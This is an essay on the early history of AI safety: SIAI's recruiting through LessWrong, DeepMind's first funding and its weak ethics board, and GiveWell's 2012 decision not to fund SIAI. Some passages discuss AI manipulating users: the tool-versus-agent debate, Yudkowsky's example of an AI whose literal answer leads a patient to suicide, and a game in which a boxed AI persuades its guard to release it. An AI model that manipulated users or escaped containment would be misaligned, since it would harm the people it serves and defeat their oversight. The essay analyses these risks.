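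### How free essays became a recruiting channel

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that SIAI needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He instead wrote the material as a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 he used the existing posts as the initial content for LessWrong. By that April he had finished several hundred posts on probability, self-deception, science and AI, which readers call the Sequences.

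The essays were free to read, and most of them weren't about AI. Readers could argue in the comments and write their own posts on LessWrong, where SIAI's staff could see who was talented. In 2009 the institute began a programme for visiting fellows, many of whom had discovered it through the site, and it described LessWrong that year as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". The essays were long and demanding, so the readers who stayed tended to be people who liked following an abstract argument to the end, roughly the kind of people SIAI needed.

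In 2010 Yudkowsky also began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry is a young scientist. Several of MIRI's larger donors first learned of the institute through it. Ngo thinks it was much better at finding people who could think clearly about alignment than later attempts to win prestige were.

LessWrong's surveys of its readers give some idea of its audience. *2023 survey results* (2024) lists 166 responses in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,636 in 2013, 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. But these numbers depend partly on how widely each survey was advertised. The organiser of the 2023 survey had it advertised in one place after another to see how many responses each brought in, and the responses came in bursts. Readership probably didn't fall by 98% between 2016 and 2020. The totals also don't measure how many readers ever did anything about AI.

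Paul Christiano's career helps show how the channel worked. He was active on LessWrong from 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013, including papers that used MIRI's approach. He then developed an alternative, which assumed that people would build AGI with methods much like existing ones. He later joined OpenAI and worked on training language models with human ratings of their answers, a technique used in ChatGPT. Ngo, who tells this story in *What just happened?*, thinks the work did more for capabilities than for safety. If he is right, Christiano had a large influence, but it is doubtful whether that influence was good.

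Carl Shulman played a game with Yudkowsky in August 2005. Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box, and Shulman played the guard, who had to decide whether to let it out and chose to do so. Shulman later worked at the institute, became one of the field's better-known researchers, and argued with MacAskill about the value of neglected fields.

Luke Muehlhauser, a blogger who posted on LessWrong, joined SIAI as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by November. Timelines credits him with making it more professional, improving its standing with donors and turning it towards research. Amy Willey Labenz joined as an intern in September 2009 and uncovered that year's theft within two months. She became chief operating officer and produced the last three Summits. She later organised EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruism movement, in some years.

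Other recruits left. One engineer at Google joined as a research associate hoping to do mathematics. He found less of it than he expected, along with a lot of email about saving the world, and dropped out the same year. We therefore can't infer from four successful careers how often the recruitment channel worked.

### What people in the field said had brought them there

The most systematic evidence is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in autumn 2020 of people who did, or might do, what the funder considered high-priority work for the long-run future, mostly on AI, pandemics, or building the movement. Advisers in each field helped staff choose people whose careers seemed especially valuable and had come to their attention since mid-2017. Open Philanthropy reports that 217 of the 242 people invited replied, or about 90%. Each respondent could claim $200 for themselves or a charity, and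 the questions probably took about three hours.

The survey measured credit in four ways. It first asked people to think of anything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, and to choose the four most important. The second measure counted everything they mentioned while answering. The survey then showed them a list of 34 organisations, authors' works and meeting places, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. An influence scored 1 point for helping slightly, 3 for helping and 10 for helping a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering. Finally, people picked the three items on the list that had helped them most.

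Across these measures, organisations got 60–70% of the credit given to the listed items. Books, blogs and other writing got 20–30%, and groups and forums got 10–20%. When Open Philanthropy included personal conversations, which it did only for the first measure, the shares were roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for particular people, 15% for writing and 10% for groups and forums.

Yudkowsky's writing was one of a handful of influences that did well on nearly every measure, along with the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a second tier, scoring high on some measures and lower on others. But respondents were asked to credit Yudkowsky's essays separately from the site, so neither result reflects the full effect of what SIAI had set up. No influence got more than 10% of the points. Before the survey, staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts had done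 over a hundred times as much as the rest, but the highest score was only about forty times the lowest.

Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* warns that the survey responses are almost entirely success stories, since anyone an influence had driven away completely would not have been invited. This matters particularly for LessWrong, because items connected with the rationalists drew negative reactions more often than the others, even from people who had stayed. The sample was also narrow in educational background. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of fifteen leading universities.

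Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted. Replies weren't anonymous, and many respondents worked in fields that Open Philanthropy funded. In a sample of fifty, about a fifth named one organisation, work or forum among the most important things in their lives, but chose a different one over it when shown the list.

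The survey's greatest limitation for judging the years before 2012 is its timing. Most of the influences respondents reported took effect between 2015 and 2018, and half of the respondents first encountered the ideas in 2015 or later. Christiano's generation is largely missing from the sample. The survey therefore shows that the essays were still drawing people in years after Yudkowsky wrote them, but it probably understates LessWrong's importance at its height.

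Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Of the 813 effective altruists who said in 2014 where they had first heard of the movement, 31% named LessWrong, about twice as many as named a friend. By 2019 LessWrong's share had fallen to about a tenth, and *EA Survey 2022* lists it among the sources that had become less common. These figures cover effective altruism as a whole, so they are only a rough guide to AI safety, but they suggest that LessWrong mattered most when people had few other ways to find the movement.

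### Would they have come anyway?

None of these percentages is a counterfactual estimate. Someone who gives LessWrong full credit for their career might have found the same ideas elsewhere a year later. There is a little evidence on this in the 2020 survey, where people in 13 of the 217 cases described finding two parts of the movement independently, often effective altruism and either the rationalists or Bostrom. Losing one route might have changed little for them. Open Philanthropy thought the true number was much higher, because no question covered this.

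About a third of first encounters involved a friend or other personal contact, but no single person had introduced more than two respondents. If a friend merely recommended Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story and the reader then spent months on LessWrong, Rose credited the story. He reasoned that many people could have recommended it, but no other story could have had the same effect. This is sensible up to a point, but another book might have worked nearly as well.

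Kurzweil was the obvious alternative to Yudkowsky before 2010 and had far more readers. Yet respondents only occasionally mentioned futurism like his when describing how they first encountered the ideas. This may be partly because his readers moved in other circles and were never invited to respond. But Kurzweil also told people that the Singularity would go well, which gave them a reason to build AI and much less reason to make it safe. Without SIAI, he would probably have drawn some of the same people into AI, but for a different purpose.

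Stuart Russell, co-author with Norvig of the standard AI textbook, is a better candidate, because he could reach students who would never have read a blog. But he wasn't independent of SIAI. The textbook's December 2009 edition, the first to mention Friendly AI, cited Yudkowsky. Russell might well have reached similar conclusions without Yudkowsky, but it isn't obvious that he would have done so any sooner.

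Without the Sequences, the progress of AI itself would have been the strongest influence drawing people into the field. Once neural networks took off in 2012, any bright student could see that machines might one day outdo people, and some would have asked what happened next. Most of those who entered the field after about 2016 would probably have done so anyway, though perhaps with different ideas about what the problem was. This is less likely for people who started in 2010, when there was little in AI to worry them.

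SIAI probably brought these early recruits into the field several years sooner. Those years can be worth more than the same amount of work done later. Suppose Christiano would otherwise have begun alignment research in 2018 instead of 2013. The number of technical researchers grew by about 21% a year, so if returns are logarithmic, a year of work in 2013 was worth about 2.6 times as much as one in 2018. The five years from 2013 to 2017 add up to about nine years of work at 2018 values. If a field needs a certain size before it achieves anything, the gain is smaller.

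The Sequences were very cheap to produce. Yudkowsky wrote them in about two and a half years, so even if SIAI spent $100,000 a year on him, they cost about $250,000. For comparison, Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* asked for about $3 million in 2024 to run LessWrong and a conference venue for one year.

We can roughly estimate the cost per recruit by guessing that Yudkowsky's writing deserves 5% of the credit that the 217 respondents gave to the movement. About half of the factors they listed had nothing to do with the movement, which leaves 2.5% of 217 careers, or about five people. That is roughly $46,000 each, less than half what FHI paid to employ and support one researcher for a year. If half of them would have come anyway, the cost doubles but is still low. Including everything that SIAI spent from 2010 to 2012 raises the cost to about $580,000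 per recruit, or over a million if half would have come anyway. The estimate leaves out Christiano's generation, whose inclusion would lower the cost. It also counts people who worked on pandemics, so it understates the cost for AI safety alone.

The writing looks like a bargain on almost any assumption, but SIAI as a whole may not have been one. A donor in 2006 couldn't easily have funded the writing without funding the rest of the institute, and would have had to guess that an institute for building AI could do the most good by having its founder write blog posts about cognitive bias.

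## The first investors in DeepMind, 2010–2014

The Sequences influenced many readers slowly, but SIAI's best-known effect on the AI industry came from one introduction in 2010, when Yudkowsky helped the founders of DeepMind reach Peter Thiel, who already gave money to the institute. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the movement, argues that without the Singularity Summit DeepMind might never have started, "or at least not when it did". If DeepMind would never have started, then a small conference changed the history of AI, but if it would only have started later, the conference may only have saved a determined founder a few months of fundraising.

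### How Legg and Hassabis reached Thiel

Shane Legg was DeepMind's link to the people who worried about AI. According to his Wikipedia entry, he worked at WebMind, a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, who later became SIAI's director of research. He then took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, finishing his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", in 2008. An older copy of the entry also mentions a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001, and later to LessWrong. In 2011, after a year of trying to build AGI, he wrote on LessWrong that it was his "number 1 risk for this century".

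Demis Hassabis came to AI by another route. He was a chess prodigy who wrote the software for the best-selling computer game Theme Park as a teenager. He later ran a games company, Elixir, which folded, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him at length for *The Infinity Machine*, dates Hassabis's ambition to build powerful AI to about age 17. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, quotes a passage describing Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd". He met Legg in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a researcher, so they didn't need SIAI to introduce them.

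Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Summit in 2010. The programme on MIRI's website lists a talk by Hassabis on a new approach to AGI that combined neuroscience with machine learning. Legg spoke on how to measure intelligence and joined Yudkowsky and Goertzel on a panel.

Accounts differ on how Hassabis approached Thiel. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced the two men, and that Hassabis made his approach at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. He saw a chessboard in the living room and already knew that Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the reporters. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit itself and caught his interest with a remark about the balance between bishops and knights, without mentioning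 his company. Thiel invited him home the next day, and Hassabis then made his pitch.

Mallaby's talk left Yudkowsky out, but his book apparently includes him. According to *Book Review*, a 2026 post on the blog Millicosm, the book says that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The journalist Keach Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders. The introduction itself is therefore well supported. The accounts disagree mainly about where Hassabis first talked to Thiel, which is a minor point. His year of preparation is more important because it suggests that he had decided to approach Thiel well before the Summit and needed only an introduction.

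Yudkowsky could get Hassabis a hearing but not the money, and Thiel's partner Luke Nosek seems to have been just as important to the investment. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and that the other partners at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, were reluctant to invest in a company in London. Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings and persuaded them to invest.

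### Who invested, and how much

Metz and colleagues report that Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. The history *DeepMind and Google* gives the same amount and says that DeepMind raised £2 million in total. Salon reports an investment of $1.85 million, and Mallaby reports $2 million for half the company, which valued DeepMind at $4 million.

According to *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company. If this applies to the first £1.4 million, Thiel's stake was worth about $115 million at the sale, just under a fifth of the $600 million price the same account gives. Later rounds must then have diluted his half of the company considerably.

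DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through SIAI's network. He had funded SIAI for years, but he wanted AI sooner. In a talk at the 2009 Summit, he said that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because he thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. His investment in DeepMind therefore should not be counted as safety money.

Jaan Tallinn fits the description better. He was sceptical about the danger until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed*. Tallinn has said that his investment fund took no part in DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, correcting occasional accounts that he and Thiel had funded it from the start. He now thinks he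 failed. The sale to Google was presumably profitable for him, so that judgement makes sense only if he had also wanted to influence how companies built AI.

Elon Musk met Hassabis about two years after the first round, at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Metz and colleagues report that Musk hadn't thought of this and soon invested to be closer to the technology. LittleSis, a database of business connections, also lists the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister and the venture firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners.

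By the time of the sale, DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had about 50 employees, according to figures from the news site Re/code repeated in *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*. The first round was only about 6% of the total, but it mattered because it came when the company had nothing to show.

DeepMind found it harder to raise money in later rounds. *Book review* says that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on further investment, finding DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund did invest in the third round but pulled out of leading it at the last minute. Its partners kept asking what the product would be, which exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would transform every product. According to the Millicosm review, he was also spending half his time raising money in California and hated it.

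### What safety-minded investors got for their money

The investors got access. Tallinn sat on DeepMind's board, and SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a short official biography, describes him as a former "investor director" of the company. A director can ask questions, hear plans early and argue with the founders. But a shareholder with 1% can't block much, and an investor whose board seat comes with shares usually loses it when the shares are sold. In January 2014 Google bought all of DeepMind. Musk made a profit and lost whatever say he had, and the other outside investors were in much the same position.

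Reports of the price vary. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) repeats Re/code's figure of $400 million, while *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reports more than $500 million. Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. Re/code's figure may have been in pounds rather than dollars. If the price was $650 million or more, Tallinn's 1% was worth more than $6 million, over three times what the whole AI safety field spent in 2014.

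The sale also produced an ethics board, for which the founders deserve more credit than the investors. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. These were remarkable terms for a four-year-old company with no product to obtain. According to *Book review*, Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest for the board.

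It is less clear how much the founders gave up for the safety conditions. Metz and colleagues say that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, which suggests that they gave up money for safety. Mallaby gives another reason for turning Facebook down. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as excited about those as about AI, so Hassabis decided he wasn't serious. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Google had far more computing power. Both explanations may be true, but on Mallaby's account the founders would probably have chosen Google even without an ethics board.

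The board achieved very little. It first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, listened to DeepMind's plans and soon backed a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed, according to a passage from Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review*. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind still refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

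DeepMind's leaders then sought more independence from Google. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profits use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which was nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for in 2014. By August 2026, according to the Millicosm *Book Review*, DeepMind had no oversight committee and was selling military technology to the government.

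Hassabis gave up running the lab that month. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that he became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) says employees saw the change as moving power from London to Google's California headquarters. The change also weakened whatever protection the founders' views had offered.

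The conditions were obviously weak because they needed someone outside the company to enforce them, and Tallinn and Musk could not. After the sale, the investors who might have cared about the conditions no longer owned any of the company, and DeepMind depended on Google for its budget. Mallaby estimates that Google spent almost $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research over the following decade, so in a typical year it put in nearly twenty times as much as all the earlier investors had. The founders' main leverage was a threat to leave.

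DeepMind's technical safety team lasted longer. The company had one by 2017, when Legg and others there worked with Paul Christiano at OpenAI on training AI systems with human preferences, and its safety researchers were still publishing in 2025. The investors are hard to credit for this either, because Legg already thought AGI was the century's greatest risk in 2011, and by 2017 the outside shareholders had been gone for three years. If the early movement helped create the team, it was probably through the ideas Legg met on SL4 and LessWrong, which cost almost nothing to run.

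The investors made a profit, so their access to DeepMind ended up costing them nothing. But nobody in 2010 could count on a fiftyfold return, and anyone who could would have invested whether or not it brought influence. The investments mattered for safety only if Tallinn and Musk made DeepMind more careful than other shareholders would have, and there is little sign that they did.

### DeepMind without the Summit

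The early movement may have had much more influence on whether DeepMind started than on how it behaved. But the founders arrived at the Summit with each other, a technical approach, and Hassabis's long-standing determination to build AGI. Thiel described him to Mallaby as a missionary with one company in him, and Mallaby thinks he would gladly have done the work at a university if he could have. Hassabis would probably not have given up after one missed meeting. At Elixir, he had persuaded backers to fund a very ambitious game even after its demonstration crashed at a festival.

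They also had Legg's contacts. If SIAI had cancelled the 2010 Summit but otherwise carried on, Legg could have emailed Yudkowsky to ask for an introduction to Thiel, which might have delayed them by a few weeks. Reaching Thiel would have been much harder if SIAI had never existed, because Legg would have had no Yudkowsky to ask and there would have been no conference where Thiel regularly heard about AGI.

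Mallaby thinks Thiel was the only option. He said there was "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. His evidence about London predates DeepMind by more than a decade. When Hassabis tried to raise money there in the late 1990s, a venture capitalist took him to lunch, gave him too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader.

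The price is better evidence that the founders had no other offer. They gave up half of their company for about $2 million, and people with a second offer seldom accept such terms. Sam Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, though Salon notes that Altman was partly trolling. But none of these accounts names an investor who turned DeepMind down in 2010, and a founder who spent a year preparing to pitch one investor may not have asked many others.

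The later investors are weak evidence that Thiel was replaceable. Tallinn had come to AI safety through Yudkowsky, and Musk met Hassabis through Thiel's fund. Horizons Ventures and Banister are more plausible replacements, but they may have invested only because Thiel had taken the risk first.

By the end of 2012, however, money was no longer scarce. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto showed how well a neural network could recognise objects, then held an auction to decide which company would hire them. They stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google. Google and Facebook were soon trying to buy DeepMind too. Anyone with Hassabis's record and Legg's expertise could have found a backer by the end of 2012, so the longest plausible delay is a little over two years.

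The likely delay is shorter. Suppose DeepMind, without SIAI, had a 50% chance of finding similar funding within about six months, a 30% chance of finding it after a year, and a 20% chance of finding none until the rush of late 2012. The expected delay is then about one year. These probabilities are guesses, but only fairly extreme ones would put the expected delay below six months or above eighteen.

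SIAI spent $645,000 in total in 2010, and an introduction cost almost none of it. Bringing forward a company as important as DeepMind by a year is a very large effect for so little money, though someone afraid of AGI might reasonably have wanted to prevent it.

DeepMind's early start gave it two years to hire before the largest companies began bidding for AI researchers. It later had to drop out of the auction for Hinton's team as the price rose. If Hassabis and Legg had still been looking for money at the end of 2012, Google might have just hired them. They would then have had no company to sell and no way to demand an ethics board. Given what happened to the board, though, the loss to safety would probably have been small.

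## GiveWell's decision not to fund the Singularity Institute, 2012

Unlike DeepMind's investors, who stood to make money whatever happened to AI safety, donors to SIAI had to decide whether the influence alone was worth buying. Holden Karnofsky considered that question for years, and in 2012 he published a detailed case against donating. GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, had until then concentrated on fields such as international aid. Its new project, GiveWell Labs, could consider giving of any kind, and people kept asking for its view of SIAI. Karnofsky was well placed to recognise SIAI as a bargain, if an open-minded outsider could have done so.

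In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit, but he didn't think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors. He interviewed its staff in February 2011 and later discussed the organization at length with Jaan Tallinn. On 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, where SIAI's supporters would see it. He thought donors would probably help SIAI's mission more by withholding money than by giving it, although he accepted that SIAI should have some funding.

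### Tools and agents

As Karnofsky understood SIAI's case, someone might build AGI within 20 to 100 years, and it would pursue its goals too effectively for anyone to stop it. Almost any goals would be disastrous for people unless its makers took great care, so someone had to develop a theory of "Friendliness" before AGI was built. He had three objections.

Karnofsky's first objection applied even if SIAI did its work superbly. He put the chance of disaster from switching on an AGI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was Friendly. Its makers, he argued, would be betting everything on a complicated, untested theory. He quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. He added that the AI's makers might choose the wrong values,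 or that the AI might have a mistaken picture of the world.

His second objection was that SIAI had ignored the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both work out which action would score best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool only shows the user what it found. Google Maps is a tool because it compares routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. It has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work the same way and would be much safer if it did. People could even use it to study how to make a safe agent, which might make SIAI's earlier theories unnecessary. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he expected AGI to do so too. He thought SIAI was promoting the more dangerous design by concentrating on Friendly agents.

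Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build AI agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought the remedy would be security measures to stop them, which the Singularity Institute wasn't working on.

His third objection was that SIAI's scenario required too many specific things to happen. He argued that specialised AI systems might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He also argued that programmers judged a system like Siri largely by whether it helped people, so they might make AI Friendly in the course of making it intelligent. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that SIAI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless.

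Karnofsky also mentioned more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near and whether it would be as powerful as SIAI believed. If those had been his only doubts, he would have found SIAI's scenario likely enough to justify investing in it. He therefore rejected SIAI's solution much more firmly than its warning.

### The organisation

Karnofsky also doubted that SIAI was capable of its mission. It had published an enormous amount without clearly answering any of his three objections, and it had few impressive endorsements. People pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he couldn't find a statement from either endorsing SIAI's specific views, and he suspected they disagreed after watching them at the Summits. SIAI had also passed up chances to test itself, for instance by producing a commercially successful invention.

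The Singularity Institute's staff and supporters nevertheless seemed to consider themselves unusually rational. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them. But he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which wouldn't show that their author could play.

SIAI's staff were supposed to be working out how to build a Friendly AI, but to Karnofsky they seemed more occupied with LessWrong posts, rationality training and popular books. When he interviewed them in 2011, one of their projects was a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet. He was also concerned about a 2009 theft that had cost SIAI more than a fifth of its budget for that year.

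Supporters told Karnofsky that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone promises a prize so large that it seems worth paying for, however unlikely it is. He noted that SIAI's most prominent figures also rejected the argument. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money into a fund reserved for that cause and wait for a better organisation.

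### Replies and concessions

Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a tool sounds safe when described in English but much less safe once someone tries to specify it mathematically. A tool has to explain its plans, so it needs some measure of which possible explanation is best. If that measure depends on how the user reacts, the tool is in effect trying to influence the user.

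Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that he will certainly die soon, and the patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people could not always check a tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they might have to trust its prediction of how the protein would fold. He concluded that building a tool would require much the same safety experts as building an agent, and said SIAI was trying to recruit them.

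He also disputed that most software runs as a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them. He defended SIAI's failure to discuss the idea by pointing out that leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hadn't thought it the obvious solution either.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, answered the rest and agreed with much of it. He accepted that SIAI's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and had barely tried to get them, and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. SIAI had won court judgments against the two former employees who stole from it, and now had several people checking its accounts. He also added an economic argument about tools. Agents would be more powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful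 enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser recalled phoning SIAI's advisers after he took over. Most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the organisation had managed to do so. He also said he didn't completely deny that tools might be somewhat safer.

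Karnofsky conceded less at the time. He agreed that some of his criticisms were weaker if SIAI's mission was broad, such as reducing AI risk in whatever way it could. But he argued that a broad mission gave donors fewer results to check, so they would need more confidence in the staff. He also thought SIAI should be compared with every charity asking for money, whereas Muehlhauser had compared it mainly with others working on AI risk.

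Karnofsky's biggest mistake about SIAI was probably to undervalue its recruiting. Muehlhauser explained that SIAI had too little money and too few mathematicians for a proper research team, so it had concentrated on building a movement, and he cited the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit. Karnofsky said he had enjoyed all three but found them insufficient. He treated the Sequences mainly as evidence of Yudkowsky's competence, though most of their value lay in the people who read them. He therefore listed as distractions much of what made SIAI worth its cost. He had some excuse, since nobody in 2012 had systematic evidence of how many readers had changed careers.

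### How the tool argument has aged

Both sides were partly right about tools. The first version of ChatGPT mostly answered questions and left people to decide what to do, which was closer to Karnofsky's picture than to SIAI's. But he had imagined a program that calculated a score for each option and then showed its reasoning. Large neural networks have no such separate, readable step, so their users never got the transparency that was supposed to make tools safe.

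AI systems also did not remain tools. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how he automated his own work. He first wrote a program that answered a question, and once it proved reliable, he let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies later did much the same with language models, and by 2026 their agents were writing and running software on their own. Muehlhauser's economic argument has therefore held up better than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the norm.

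### From refusal to $30 million

Karnofsky changed his view gradually. In a January 2014 conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), he said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category than existential risks, and doubted that the distinction was sharp. GiveWell Labs became Open Philanthropy, which made its first AI safety grant in 2015 and soon adopted AI risk as a major focus.

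In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had guessed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying and hadn't bothered to explain them. The difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of them. He stopped believing the experts had such reasons as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and heard reports of the Puerto Rico conference. Most of the experts had not studied the risks of advanced AI, and according to a passage collected by Quotewise, he came to think that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on those risks.

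He also changed his mind about the people who had raised the alarm, writing for Open Philanthropy that he had once seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists but now thought they had been early to notice an important issue. He sounds less dismissive in the 2010 post than this description suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer document behind the 2016 post, says his views had also changed on the importance of metrics and "feedback loops". Their absence had been one of his main complaints about SIAI in 2012.

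In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI (the renamed SIAI) $500,000, partly to compensate it for the time it had spent on a review of its technical work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and university groups almost $10 million. It also gave OpenAI $30 million, about two-thirds of that year's total, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had commented on a draft of the 2012 critique. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good information about OpenAI but made it harder for him to judge the organization impartially.

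OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant seemed to add only 3%. Richard Ngo points out that OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total. If so, it mattered far more to OpenAI than it seemed to at the time.

### What the same money could buy in 2012

SIAI spent $1.3 million in 2012, so $30 million would have funded it for nearly 23 years at that rate. It couldn't have used anywhere near that much. Muehlhauser thought a Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year, as well as exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. A grant of $500,000 would have been more realistic. All of SIAI's staff except Yudkowsky reportedly earned between $42,000 and $48,000, so this would have paid at least ten more people for a year, if SIAI could have found that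 many worth hiring.

Donors also had a better option in FHI, which published regularly in academic journals and had none of SIAI's management problems. In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser mentioned that FHI had spent the previous nine months working on AI risk. The three researchers FHI wanted but couldn't afford in late 2012 would have cost about £231,000 (roughly $370,000) for a year. A donor who accepted every one of Karnofsky's criticisms of SIAI as an organisation could therefore have funded work on AI risk without waiting for someone to found a better institute.

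The five-year delay probably did less harm than the field's growth since then would suggest. The field spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016. If it spent the same amounts in 2012 and 2017 respectively, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar did 3.8 times as much good in 2012 as in 2017. But a dollar invested at 5% after inflation would have grown to $1.28 over those five years, which reduces the advantage of giving early to a factor of about three. If returns instead follow the S-curve, and an extra dollar does the most good when the field spends $10 million a year, waiting was about three and a half times better.

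But this comparison assumes that each dollar buys work of the same quality. No donor could have bought the board seat in 2012, because OpenAI didn't exist yet. The seat offered a possible say in one of the most important AI companies, whereas three more researchers at Oxford would have offered only their research. DeepMind's investors had found, however, that a board seat gave them little control over what the company did with AI. OpenAI was also building powerful AI as well as studying how to make it safe, so donations to it could do harm in ways that donations to FHI could not.

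### Was the refusal a mistake?

In 2026, Ngo criticized Karnofsky for paying too much attention to prestige. Karnofsky had first heard SIAI's arguments in 2007 and took about eight years to change his mind. He later recalled that the lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise had been "the most important data point" about the institute. Ngo argues that by the time Karnofsky came around, MIRI's foresight was strong evidence that it understood the problem, and a funder willing to take risks on unconventional ideas should have given it more money than it could use. Instead, most of the money went to OpenAI and universities. In a later comment, Ngo said he blamed Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake right after those eight years, and mostly didn't blame him for the delay itself.

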